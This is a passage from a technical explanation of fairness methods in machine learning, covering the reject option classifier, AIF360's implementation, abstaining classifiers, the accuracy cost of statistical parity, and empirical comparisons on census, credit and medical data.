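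Random rejection doesn't fit the model either. In the earlier example where the employer turned down half of the suitable women at random, the correct thresholds were 0.25 for women and 0.50 for men. A reject option classifier that uses 0.25 for women has to use 0.75 for men, so it refuses men with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.75, even though their records were accurate. And if the merit score reflects prejudice, for instance by drawing on biased school marks, the prejudice also affects cases that aren't borderline.

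A further difficulty is that Kamiran and colleagues train the classifier without the sensitive attribute and use the attribute only when relabelling. Suppose half the people whose merit is exactly at the pass mark are men and half are women, and the biased decision-maker accepted 70% of these men and 30% of these women. A model that uses sex as an input gives the men a probability of 70% and the women 30%, so θ = 0.7 sets both thresholds at the same level of merit. A model that uses only merit gives all of them 50%. The fair threshold is then 50% for both sexes, and θ = 0.7 would favour women over men who have somewhat more merit. Kamiran and colleagues reply that the model learns the bias anyway, through features that stand in for sex. How much of the bias it learns depends on the data, as the deletion experiments showed.

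To test their approach on less biased labels, Kamiran and colleagues trained on the Dutch census of 1971 and tested on that of 2001. The gap between men and women in the label, economic status, fell from 58.66 points in 1971 to less than half that in 2001. As they raised θ, accuracy improved until the gap in the predictions had fallen to about 20 points, then declined. Prejudice in the older labels could explain this, but so could the change in Dutch women's economic position over those thirty years. Because of that change, raising women's selection rate could have improved accuracy in 2001 even if every label from 1971 had been correct.

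### Ensembles and situation testing

The basic method also works with the average of several models' posterior probabilities. A variant called ensemble rejection uses the models' votes instead, so it can include models that don't produce probabilities. If four of five models vote to accept someone, the confidence is 80%. The classifier decides by the person's group when the confidence is θ or less. In the simplest version, any disagreement among the models puts a person in the critical region, and the developer controls the region's size by choosing models that are more or less alike.

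On the data about American communities, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar cases, disagreed on 36.55% of cases. Deciding those cases by group membership alone was enough to remove the gap, but they made up more than a third of all decisions. Some of them may not have been close cases, since models can also disagree because one of them is poor.

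Situational rejection, the other variant, adds a check before relabelling. It imitates situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of similarly qualified applicants from different groups. For each person in the critical region, the algorithm finds the k most similar people in the other group and gives that person the label most of them have.

The woman who scored 40% is a native with a high-school diploma. The two men most like her are also natives with that diploma, and the employer accepted both, so the algorithm accepts her. The man who scored 69% shares exactly one of his three other features with each of the five women, so they are all equally similar to him. The employer refused three of them, so the algorithm rejects him if it counts all five. With a smaller k, the result would depend on how it breaks the tie.

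Situational rejection changes fewer decisions than the basic method, so it may need a wider critical region to close the same gap. In the experiments by Kamiran and colleagues, the two methods gave similar combinations of accuracy and parity. Situational rejection was slower because it has to search for neighbours, and it took 55 seconds on Census Income, compared with 14 for the basic method.

### What θ guarantees

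Raising θ can only add acceptances in the disadvantaged group and refusals in the advantaged group, so the statistical parity difference never rises. It starts at the ordinary classifier's value and ends at −100 points, when group membership decides every case. If the difference is positive at the start, it has to cross zero. A developer can find the crossing by trying values of θ on validation data. This requires people's scores and groups but not their labels.

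Unlike reweighing, the reject option classifier offers a guarantee about decisions, but that guarantee holds only for the data used to choose θ. Even there, parity may be approximate. In a group of five, changing one decision changes the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. A decision tree also gives everyone at the end of the same branch the same score, so a small change in θ can switch many decisions at once. The guarantee does not cover other fairness measures. Among people with a positive label, the classifier at θ = 0.7 accepts three of the four men and both women, which violates equal opportunity.

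A developer also has to count actual decisions when tuning, because groups with the same average probability can have different acceptance rates. Suppose every man scores 60%, while half of the women score 90% and half score 30%. The average is 60% for both sexes, but a 50% cut-off accepts all of the men and half of the women. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, call equality in the model's own probabilities model-based independence and equality in the final decisions actual independence. The two differ because a cut-off turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, and because a model may not be able to represent the true distribution. When they adapted the reject option classifier to aim for actual independence, its fairness improved greatly.

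### Poorly calibrated scores

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% have a positive label. Tuning θ for parity works without calibration because it only involves counting decisions. But calibration affects who ends up in the critical region, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that poor estimates of uncertainty lead to inappropriate regions.

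Some distortions of the scores are harmless. Naive Bayes often gives scores that are too close to 0% or 100%, because it counts related features as separate pieces of evidence. If this stretches the scores equally on both sides of 50% and in both groups, a higher θ gives the same decisions as the undistorted scores would.

Distortions that differ between groups are more serious. Suppose a model underestimates women's chances by 15 percentage points, so that a woman who scores 30% has a 45% chance of a positive label. At θ = 0.7, the classifier then accepts women whose true probability is at least 45%. The implied cost ratio for women is 55/45, or about 1.2, instead of the 2.33 in the loss matrix. The selection rates may still match, but the developer no longer knows how the classifier trades off false positives against false negatives.

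### Differences with an explanation

Some gaps have a legitimate cause, and Kamiran and colleagues give the example of women applying more often to competitive university programmes. They split the statistical parity difference into a part that such factors explain and a remainder, which they call illegal discrimination. To calculate the explained part, they take the difference between the shares of men and women who apply to each programme, multiply it by the average of the two sexes' acceptance rates there, and add up the results across programmes.

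For example, suppose medicine accepts 20% of both male and female applicants, and engineering accepts 60% of both. If 75% of women and 25% of men choose medicine, the overall acceptance rates are 30% for women and 50% for men. The explained part of the gap is (0.25 − 0.75) × 20 + (0.75 − 0.25) × 60 = 20 points, which is the whole gap. To reach parity here, a classifier must accept women at a higher rate than men in at least one programme.

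Kamiran and colleagues report that raising θ removes the illegal part of the discrimination first and the explained part afterwards. On Census Income, the illegal part fell almost to zero when age or working hours was the explanatory factor. The relabelling rule does not use explanatory factors, so this order is an experimental finding and not a guarantee. A developer who wants to keep the explained part has to stop raising θ before full parity.

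### The version in AIF360

AIF360 replaces θ with two settings, a threshold t and a margin m. Its critical region runs from t − m to t + m, so the threshold is t − m for the disadvantaged group and t + m for the advantaged group. The original method is the special case with t = 0.5 and m = θ − 0.5. Because t can differ from 0.5, the two thresholds don't have to be equally far from 0.5. With t = 0.375 and m = 0.125, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5, the correct pair for the employer who turned down suitable women at random.

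By default, the code tries 100 values of t between 0.01 and 0.99, with 50 margins for each. It calculates a fairness measure for each of the 5,000 combinations. The measure can be the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positive rates) or the average odds difference (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates). The code keeps the combinations whose measure lies between −0.05 and 0.05 and selects the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases. This search requires labels, unlike the search for parity alone.

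If no combination meets the bounds, version 0.2.3 of the code issues a warning and selects the combination with the lowest value of the measure. AIF360 subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so the lowest value is the largest gap against the disadvantaged group, and the fallback selects the worst setting for that group. The fallback should rarely be needed for statistical parity with the default bounds, since accepting almost everyone or almost no one brings the difference close to zero. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.reject_option_classification* runs the same search but falls back on the value closest to zero.

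AIF360 also has a version for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. This version defaults to t = 0.5 and m = 0.1, which is the original method with θ = 0.6, and leaves the search to a separate step. The documentation's example excludes settings with a difference below −0.1 but sets no upper limit, so a setting that strongly favours the disadvantaged group would pass.

AIF360's demonstration notebook, *demo reject option classification.ipynb*, shows how well parity holds for new people. It trains a logistic regression on 70% of each data set, tunes the two settings on 15% and tests them on the remaining 15%. The table gives the statistical parity difference in percentage points, where a positive number means a gap against the disadvantaged group.

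| Data set and attribute | Test data, before | Tuning data, after | Test data, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 35.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Census Income, race | 22.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| German credit, sex | 0.3 | −4.3 | −4.1 |
| German credit, age | 32.3 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 27.2 | −2.3 | 3.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 24.9 | 4.7 | −5.8 |

All six differences are within 5 points on the tuning data, and four remain so on the test data. The other two are still much smaller than before the adjustment. For sex in the German data, the adjustment created a gap of 4.1 points where there had been almost none. The German data set has only 1,000 records, so the tuning and test sets contain 150 people each, and true positive rates are calculated from only some of them. When the goal of the search was equal opportunity between age groups in this data, the gap was 2.1 points on the tuning data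 but 43.3 on the test data, up from 35.6 before the adjustment.

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the documentation of several fairness libraries and found no statement of what AIF360's version guarantees.

### Classifiers that really abstain

A classifier with a true reject option passes doubtful cases to a person or a better model. The share of cases it decides itself is its coverage. Abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining cases, but it can widen the gaps between groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict high incomes in American data and let it abstain on roughly the least certain 20% of cases. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners whom the model missed fell only for white men and rose for other groups, and the difference between white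 men and black women reached 40 percentage points.

Their own classifier, IFAC, checks predictions for unfairness as well as uncertainty. It first looks for subgroups that the model treats differently from similar people, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. For a person in one of these subgroups, it finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, here white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the shares with a positive label differ by more than 30 points, IFAC treats the prediction as potentially unfair. What it does next depends on the model's confidence:

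| Prediction | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Keep | Abstain |
| Potentially unfair | Abstain | Reverse |

The reject option classifier reverses every uncertain refusal in the disadvantaged group and every uncertain acceptance in the advantaged group. IFAC reverses an uncertain prediction only if a comparison with similar people also counts against it. On the income data, IFAC reduced the largest difference in miss rates to 20 percentage points, with an accuracy of 80%.

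When IFAC abstains because of unfairness, it also shows the reviewer why. Lenders and colleagues describe two black women in management for whom the model predicted low incomes, although most similar white men had high incomes. One worked fewer hours than many of those men, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The other matched the men in education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule it. The measured gaps cover only the cases that IFAC decides. The fairness of the whole process also depends on the reviewers, whom Lenders and colleagues leave to future studies.

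A classifier can also be uncertain because it has too little data, which is not evidence of prejudice. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that existing abstention methods don't distinguish this kind of uncertainty from cases where the evidence shows that no single answer would be fair. Its own method withholds a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. A small subgroup rarely provides that much evidence, so its members are not denied a prediction just because there are few of them.

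## Why does statistical parity cost accuracy, and how small can the cost be?

A 50% cut-off gives each person the decision that is more likely to match their label. If two groups have different selection rates under that cut-off, parity requires changing some decisions, and each new decision is less likely to match the label than the one it replaces. The loss of accuracy depends on how many decisions change and how far the predicted probabilities for those people are from 50%. Kamiran and Calders proved two theorems about the size of this loss.

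### Perfect classifiers

Theorem 1 starts from a classifier that reproduces every label, so its statistical parity difference equals the gap in the labels. Write P(d) and P(a) for the two groups' shares of the population. If the number of favourable decisions has to stay the same, the smallest possible loss is

accuracy lost = 2 × P(d) × P(a) × discrimination removed

If the number can change, it is

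accuracy lost = the smaller of P(d) and P(a) × discrimination removed

The first formula follows from counting errors among n people, with n_d in the disadvantaged group and n_a in the advantaged group. Accepting one more disadvantaged person raises that group's selection rate by 1/n_d, and refusing one more advantaged person lowers the other rate by 1/n_a. Keeping the total number of acceptances constant requires doing both, which narrows the gap by 1/n_d + 1/n_a = n/(n_d × n_a) and produces two errors. Removing a gap G therefore takes G × n_d × n_a / n such pairs. Doubling this number to count the errors and dividing by n gives the formula. If the total can vary, changing decisions only in the smaller group produces the fewest errors, because each change there moves the selection rate further.

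For the ten job applicants, the first formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, or two wrong decisions out of ten. The second formula gives the same result because the groups are equal in size. Census Income has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the gap in the labels is 19.45 points. Removing this gap from a perfect classifier's predictions lowers its accuracy by 8.6 points if the number of positive predictions stays the same, or by 6.4 points if the classifier instead labels about 3,150 more women as high earners and doesn't change its predictions for men.

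Parity lowers overall accuracy less when one group is small. If the disadvantaged group makes up 5% of the population, removing a 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 20 points when the groups are the same size. But the changes affect 38% of the disadvantaged group and only 2% of the advantaged group.

### Imperfect classifiers

Theorem 2 covers a classifier that makes mistakes and gives only yes-or-no answers. The developer can choose how many decisions to reverse in each group, but has to pick the people at random. Reversing a correct decision adds an error and reversing a wrong one removes an error, so the average loss per reversal is

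acc − (1 − acc) = 2·acc − 1

where acc is the classifier's accuracy. Both formulas from Theorem 1 are multiplied by this factor. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.7 for one that is right 85% of the time, and 0 for a coin toss, whose decisions anyone can change without loss.

In the earlier example of an employer with records on 100 men and 100 women, the classifier accepted everyone with a degree and nobody else. It was right 80% of the time, and its selection rates for men and women differed by 50 points. The formula gives a loss of 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 15 points, so parity lowers its accuracy from 80% to 65%.

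The factor uses overall accuracy, and the theorem gives an average over data sets. In a particular data set, the loss in accuracy depends on how accurate the classifier is among refused members of the disadvantaged group and accepted members of the advantaged group. If 95% of a classifier's refusals of women are correct, reversing one of those refusals at random adds 0.9 errors on average, even if the classifier's overall accuracy is 85%.

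### Borderline cases first

Most classifiers also produce scores, so a developer can change the least certain decisions first. For a person whose posterior probability of the favorable label is p, changing a refusal to an acceptance adds 1 − 2p expected errors, and changing an acceptance to a refusal adds 2p − 1. Among the ten applicants, accepting the woman at 40% adds 0.20 expected errors and refusing the man at 69% adds 0.38, for a total of 0.58, or 5.8 points of accuracy. Accuracy on these ten people still falls by 20 points, because the model fits their labels perfectly and both changes are therefore errors. If the scores are right, the expected loss on new applicants with the same scores is 5.8 points.

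Kamiran and Calders expected the accuracy loss to start small and grow at an increasing rate as parity improved. They tested this on Census Income with three kinds of classifier but did not work out the full mathematics. Using the scores to choose which decisions to reverse gave considerably better results than choosing at random. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, later proved that the loss is convex, so each further point of parity adds at least as much loss as the one before. They also showed that the loss is proportional to the population average of the distance between the posterior probability and the cut-off, counting unchanged decisions as zero. Their proof of convexity applies to the difference in selection rates but not to the disparate impact ratio.

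The saving depends on having borderline cases. In the example with degrees, everyone scores either 80% or 20%, so the loss is at least 15 points whichever people are chosen.

### The most accurate thresholds

The cheapest way to reach parity follows from comparing what each change costs with how much of the gap it closes. Accepting one more disadvantaged person costs (1 − 2p)/n in expected accuracy and closes the gap by 1/(n × P(d)). Dividing the first by the second gives the price of that change, in accuracy lost per unit of gap closed:

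disadvantaged group: P(d) × (1 − 2p)

advantaged group: P(a) × (2p − 1)

A developer who wants to lose as little accuracy as possible makes the cheapest changes first and stops at parity. Call the price of the last change λ. Every change that costs less than λ has then taken place, and solving for p gives the thresholds:

disadvantaged group: accept if p ≥ 1/2 − λ/(2P(d))

advantaged group: accept if p > 1/2 + λ/(2P(a))

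Any other set of changes that closed the same gap would replace one of these changes with one that loses more accuracy. The threshold moves further in the smaller group because each decision there has more effect on the group's selection rate. If the developer accepts a small remaining gap, the same formulas apply with a smaller λ.

Menon and Williamson proved that the best classifier has a constant threshold for each group if it can use group membership. Setting the cost parameter in their formula to one group's share of the population shifts each group's threshold in inverse proportion to the group's size. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift for the two-class case. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) states both thresholds explicitly.

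Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) give the general proof in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. The lemma applies because accuracy and the gap are both sums over individual decisions. One corollary in the paper omits the 2 from the shift's denominator, but the theorem it comes from includes it.

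Several variations follow the same pattern:

- If the number of favourable decisions is fixed, Lipton and colleagues show that group-specific thresholds are still optimal. Both thresholds then move up or down by the same additional amount, so that each group's highest-scoring members fill its share of the places.
- With more than two groups, each group has its own shift, which is again divided by twice the group's share. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several sensitive attributes at once.
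- If many people have exactly the same score, a threshold may skip over parity. In the example with degrees, ordinary thresholds equalise the selection rates only by accepting everybody or nobody. The optimal rule accepts some of the people at the threshold at random.
- If the classifier can't use group membership, the threshold varies with how strongly a person's other features indicate the group.

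Kamiran and Calders wanted classifiers of this last kind, so they treated group-specific thresholds as an upper limit on what their methods could achieve. All of these results also assume that the posterior probabilities are correct, but a developer has only estimates of them.

### Does the reject option classifier lose as little as possible?

The reject option classifier changes the most uncertain decisions, which minimizes the loss of accuracy for a given number of changes. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang claimed in 2012 that it therefore keeps the loss to a minimum. But it doesn't always minimize the loss for a given reduction in the gap between groups, because changing a decision in a small group closes more of the gap than changing an equally uncertain decision in a large one. The classifier moves both thresholds by the same amount, which is optimal only when the groups are the same size.

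Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the disadvantaged group. In both groups, scores between 20% and 80% are spread evenly, with 1% of the group's members in each percentage point. Another 30% of the advantaged group score above 80%, averaging 90%. Everyone else scores below 20%, averaging 10%. A 50% cut-off accepts 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, whose base rates are 58% and 34% respectively. The table compares three pairs of thresholds, including the pair that reweighing produces with an ideal learner that is given group membership.

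| Method | Threshold, disadvantaged | Threshold, advantaged | Remaining gap | Decisions changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option, θ = 0.65 | 35% | 65% | 0 points | 150 | 2.25 points |
| Optimal thresholds | 26% | 56% | 0 points | 96 | 1.44 points |
| Reweighing | 31% | 55% | 6 points | 76 | 0.90 points |

The reject option classifier loses over 50% more accuracy than necessary. Compared with the ordinary cut-off, it refuses 120 more advantaged applicants and accepts only 30 more disadvantaged ones. The optimal thresholds change 48 decisions in each group. With these thresholds, removing the first 15 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.36 points, and removing the remaining 15 lowers it by another 1.08.

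When scores are spread evenly like this, removing a gap G lowers accuracy by G²/4 with equal shifts and by P(d) × P(a) × G² with optimal ones. The first loss is 1/(4 × P(d) × P(a)) times the second. With the shares of men and women in Census Income, the loss would be about 13% larger with equal shifts than with optimal ones. If the disadvantaged group's share were 5%, it would be more than five times as large.

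Reweighing does not reach parity here, but it loses almost as little accuracy as possible for the part of the gap it closes. It moves the larger group's threshold less than the smaller group's, and when the base rates are not too far apart, the two shifts are in nearly the optimal proportion. However, the size of the shifts depends on the base rates, not on how much the thresholds must move to reach parity.

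Equal shifts are still the best rule if the goal is to maximize the average of the two groups' accuracies, with each group weighted equally. The optimal thresholds lower accuracy by 5.8 points in the disadvantaged group and 0.4 points in the advantaged group, while the reject option classifier lowers it by 2.25 points in both. The 2012 claim therefore holds for that average but not for overall accuracy, which is the usual measure.

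The AIF360 version can produce the optimal thresholds of 26% and 56%, using a centre of 0.41 and a margin of 0.15. But its search maximises balanced accuracy, so it may choose a different pair.

### Accuracy measured against biased labels

All of these losses are measured against the labels in the data. Kamiran and Calders' first assumption, A1, is that the goal is the most accurate classifier with zero discrimination, with accuracy measured against those labels. They admit that insisting on accuracy is debatable if a biased process produced the labels, but they keep the assumption because an evaluation based on assumptions about who was mislabelled would favour algorithms that share those assumptions.

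That is a reasonable way to avoid rigging a comparison between algorithms, but it does not make the measured loss real. In an earlier example, 80% of both men and women are suitable for a job, and the employer rejects half of the suitable women at random. The table shows two ways to reach parity, starting from equal numbers of men and women and a classifier that copies the employer's decisions perfectly. People are chosen at random within each category.

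| Decisions | Agreement with the employer | Agreement with actual suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the employer | 100% | 80% |
| Also accept two thirds of the rejected women | 80% | 87% |
| Accept one third of the rejected women and reject a quarter of the accepted men | 80% | 73% |

Both routes to parity appear to lower accuracy by 20 points, as Theorem 1 predicts. Accepting more women raises true accuracy by about 7 points, so the whole measured loss is an artefact of the labels. The other route keeps the number of acceptances constant by turning away suitable men. It lowers true accuracy by about 7 points, and the other 13 points of measured loss come from the labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines when fairness constraints can raise accuracy on the true distribution.

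If the labels are correct, the two columns are identical and the whole loss in accuracy is real. In the mortgage example, ethnicity stands in for family support that the bank cannot observe, and the labels record who repaid. If the bank moves away from the most accurate thresholds, it lends to more people who default, refuses more people who would have repaid, or both. Kamiran and Calders say that optimising accuracy is clearly right in this situation.

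Telling the two situations apart requires a second, more reliable set of labels, which developers seldom have. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the kind of assumption that Kamiran and Calders avoided, namely that unbiased labels exist but are unknown, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels was biased but otherwise trying to be accurate. It then weights the training examples to approximate training on the unbiased labels.

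Calders later helped to build a data set that has both deserved and biased labels for 856 school students (Lenders and Calders, 2022, *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*). The biased labels are people's predictions of how the students would do, which were biased against men, and the fairer labels are the students' actual results.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the predictions and tested them against both the predictions and the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate against the predictions but more accurate against the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off on the predictions, which were the biased labels, did worse on the actual results. The usual practice of comparing fairness methods on biased labels may therefore favor those that preserve more of the bias.

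This is one small data set, and Defrance and colleagues regard the actual results as less biased, not unbiased. Their ten methods did not include reweighing or the reject option classifier, although one of the ten sets a separate threshold for each group.

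## How large is the trade-off in practice?

Experiments on public data sets mostly agree with the theory that closing part of the gap between groups lowers accuracy a little and closing all of it lowers accuracy more. Researchers usually split one data set into training and test parts, so accuracy in these tests means agreement with records that may be biased.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling and two versions of massaging. They combined each technique with five learners, all on default settings: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers that use the 1, 3 or 7 most similar cases. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. They preprocessed only the training parts.

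On Census Income, preferential sampling cut the decision tree's statistical parity difference from 16.48 to 3.32 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. According to the formulas for imperfect classifiers, reversing randomly chosen decisions to reduce the difference by the same amount would have lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.2 points.

This loss is larger than it looks. In the data, 76.3% of people have a low income, so a rule that predicts a low income for everybody is right that often and satisfies statistical parity perfectly. The tree's accuracy advantage over that rule shrank from 9.75 to 8 percentage points, or by 18%.

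Reweighing kept accuracy high, but massaging and preferential sampling balanced accuracy and fairness better. With a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 to 0.11 points. Kamiran and Calders also reported large reductions with little loss of accuracy on the Dutch census and the American communities data, where the gaps started at around 40 points.

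The techniques worked better with unstable learners, whose predictions change a lot when a few training labels change. To test this, Kamiran and Calders combined massaging with a nearest-neighbour classifier and raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Both accuracy and discrimination increased. A few changed labels have less influence on the prediction when more neighbours vote.

In 2018, Kamiran and colleagues tested the reject option classifier on versions of the same three data sets, again with ten-fold cross-validation. As they raised θ from 0.5, the statistical parity difference fell fairly smoothly and reached zero at around θ = 0.9. The model that was most accurate at θ = 0.5 generally stayed accurate as the difference shrank, so a developer can choose the model first and θ afterwards. Averaging a logistic regression and a decision tree gave the best results on Census Income,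 but a single model did better on the communities data.

They also compared the reject option methods, including the ensemble and situational variants, with earlier techniques. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at a gap of 5 points.

| Data set | Reject option methods | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| American communities | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Census Income | 84.8% | 84.5% |

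The large advantage is on the smallest data set, which has 1,994 records. On the other two, the methods differ by about a point or less. Choosing the highest accuracy from the test results also favours methods with many settings to try, such as the reject option classifier, which gives a different result for every θ.

### Profit in credit scoring

A lender cares about profit more than accuracy. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) tested reweighing, the reject option classifier and six other methods on seven lending data sets of between 1,000 and 307,511 customers each. The study treated customers under 25 as the disadvantaged group. It combined both methods with logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and gradient boosting (a sequence of trees that correct one another's errors). It held back 40% of each data set for testing.

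The table shows average changes relative to a model without any fairness method, and includes two of the other methods for comparison. The disparate impact remover alters the features so that they reveal less about the group, and the prejudice remover penalises dependence on the group during training.

| Method | Profit | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in repayment among approved customers |
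|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23% | 66% smaller | 61% smaller | 38% larger |
| Reject option | −31% | 75% smaller | 75% smaller | 264% larger |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | 5% smaller | 5% smaller | 20% larger |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | 12% smaller | 9% smaller | 202% larger |

The reject option classifier reduced the first two gaps the most, followed by reweighing, and both methods substantially lowered predictive performance. The averages don't show which of the two loses less performance for the same reduction in the gaps, because each reached a different point on the trade-off. The prejudice remover had little effect on either performance or the gaps.

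*Fairness in Credit Scoring* therefore also looked at the best combinations of profit and fairness that any method reached on each data set. Bringing the gap in error rates below 20 percentage points cost an average of 4.9% of profit, compared with the most profitable model. Eliminating the gap cost more than 35%. This fits Menon and Williamson's proof that the trade-off worsens as the gap in selection rates narrows. But a gap of just under 20 points is still large. The best combinations were also chosen using the test results, so a lender who has to choose a method in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

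The profit figures assume that a good customer earns the lender 26.6 cents per euro lent. They also assume that a default costs nothing in 55% of cases, the whole loan in 10%, and an amount in between in the rest, for an average loss of 27.5 cents per euro. The formula also subtracts 26.6 cents for each good customer the lender refuses, although the lender loses no money directly by refusing. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate the fall in a lender's actual earnings. The results describe only people who had already received credit, since no one else can repay or default.

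### Medical data

*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* compared the reject option classifier with six other post-processing methods. Two of these, PSTA and GSTAR, set a separate threshold for each group. The paper tested the methods on logistic regressions, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, using 17 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute from four medical and four non-medical data sets. It measured fairness by equal opportunity and equalized odds instead of statistical parity.

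On average, the reject option classifier and PSTA best balanced fairness and predictive performance. The reject option classifier improved fairness more, while PSTA preserved more of the models' performance. GSTAR reduced the gaps considerably but lost more performance. It had particular trouble with medical data in which one outcome was rare and the disadvantaged group was small, because it has to estimate how scores are distributed within each group.

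The methods ranked differently on artificial data. PSTA and the reject option classifier did best when the two classes overlapped heavily, while GSTAR had the best trade-off when the classes were easy to separate. Before any adjustment, the models were also less fair when the classes overlapped more.

On the real data, the reject option classifier raised balanced accuracy very slightly but lowered the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The gain in balanced accuracy probably arose because the study used the version in the AIF360 software, which chooses thresholds by that measure. The usual 50% cut-off can have poor balanced accuracy when one outcome is rare, so moving the thresholds can improve it even with a fairness constraint.

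Reweighing can leave a large gap between groups in medical models. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a comparison in which a random forest trained with reweighing had the most balanced fairness results of the models tested and an accuracy of 88%. But the random forest's disparate impact ratio was 0.52, far below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8.

Research summarised in a policy brief by Stanford HAI, an AI institute, used three large data sets to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days. Reducing differences between demographic groups lowered performance on several measures. This finding is about reducing group differences in general, not about reweighing or the reject option classifier in particular.

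### Why rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the stage at which researchers measure fairness. Oldfield and colleagues compared preprocessing methods by measuring group gaps in the processed data, before training a classifier. Reweighing gets a perfect score on this test by construction. The disparate impact remover scored poorly, but it is meant to change features, so a test based on labels can't show whether it works. Results for trained models are more informative, and in the credit study they also showed a much smaller effect for the remover than for reweighing.

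Measures of performance also differ. The credit study measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good customer above a randomly chosen bad one. The reject option classifier lowered the AUC by 8.6% and reweighing by 3.2%. The reject option classifier is designed to change decisions, not to rank people, and Defrance and colleagues note that methods built for yes-or-no decisions do worse in evaluations based on scores.

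In the healthcare comparison, the order of the reject option classifier and PSTA on equalized odds depended on whether absolute or percentage changes were averaged. A small absolute change is a large percentage change when the original gap is small.

How much these methods improve fairness also depends on the base learner. Ionescu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which reweighing made a decision tree fairer but not a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the healthcare comparison, post-processing improved fairness less for gradient-boosted trees than for logistic regressions or neural networks, because the trees' predictions were already fairer.

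Accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the papers used different numbers of records from data sets with the same name. Kamiran and Calders used 48,842 records from Census Income, and the 2018 experiments used 16,281. For the Dutch census of 2001, the numbers were 60,420 and 15,150.

Chance differences between random splits can be larger than the differences between methods. The smallest credit data set has 1,000 customers, 19% of them under 25, so a test set with 40% of the data contains about 76 young customers. Even if a model approves 70% of both groups in the long run, the approval gap measured on such a test set can easily be 11 points in either direction. On the largest data set, the corresponding figure is a little over 1 point. Comparing methods on the same split removes some of this noise, and repeating the comparison on many splits removes more. Ionescu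 and colleagues ran each learner with and without reweighing on the same 3,000 simulated data sets.

Software defaults affect both the fairness methods and the models they are applied to. In AIF360's demonstration notebook, the logistic regression for Census Income starts with a gap of 35.8 points between men and women, more than twice the decision tree's 16.48. The notebook uses the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, which produces many more positive predictions than a 50% cut-off.

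Methods with the same name can also differ in practice. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* applied reweighing by resampling, which Kamiran and Calders would call uniform sampling. Documentation doesn't always make clear what a method does. Defrance and colleagues found no description of the general approach, the definition of fairness or the guarantee for AIF360's version of reweighing.

They also criticise the habit of comparing new methods with a small set of old ones, some of which may not be realistic options. The reject option classifier is often among the old methods used for comparison. *BiasGuard* (2025), which introduces a method for models already in use, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of software fairness, both include it.

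### Effects on other fairness measures

In the credit study, methods that reduced the gap in selection rates usually reduced the gap in error rates as well. The rankings of the methods on these two measures had a correlation of 0.95, and *Fairness in Credit Scoring* concludes that a risk analyst can rely on one of them. But a high correlation between rankings doesn't mean both gaps reach zero together.

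The earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 200 of them in the disadvantaged group, shows how they differ. The table shows the results of the reject option classifier for three values of θ. Each cell lists the advantaged group's result first.

| θ | Selection rate | True positive rate | Share of accepted people with a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60%, 30% | 80.2%, 57.4% | 77.5%, 65.0% |
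| 0.60 | 50%, 40% | 70.7%, 70.6% | 82.0%, 60.0% |
| 0.65 | 45%, 45% | 65.3%, 76.1% | 84.2%, 57.5% |

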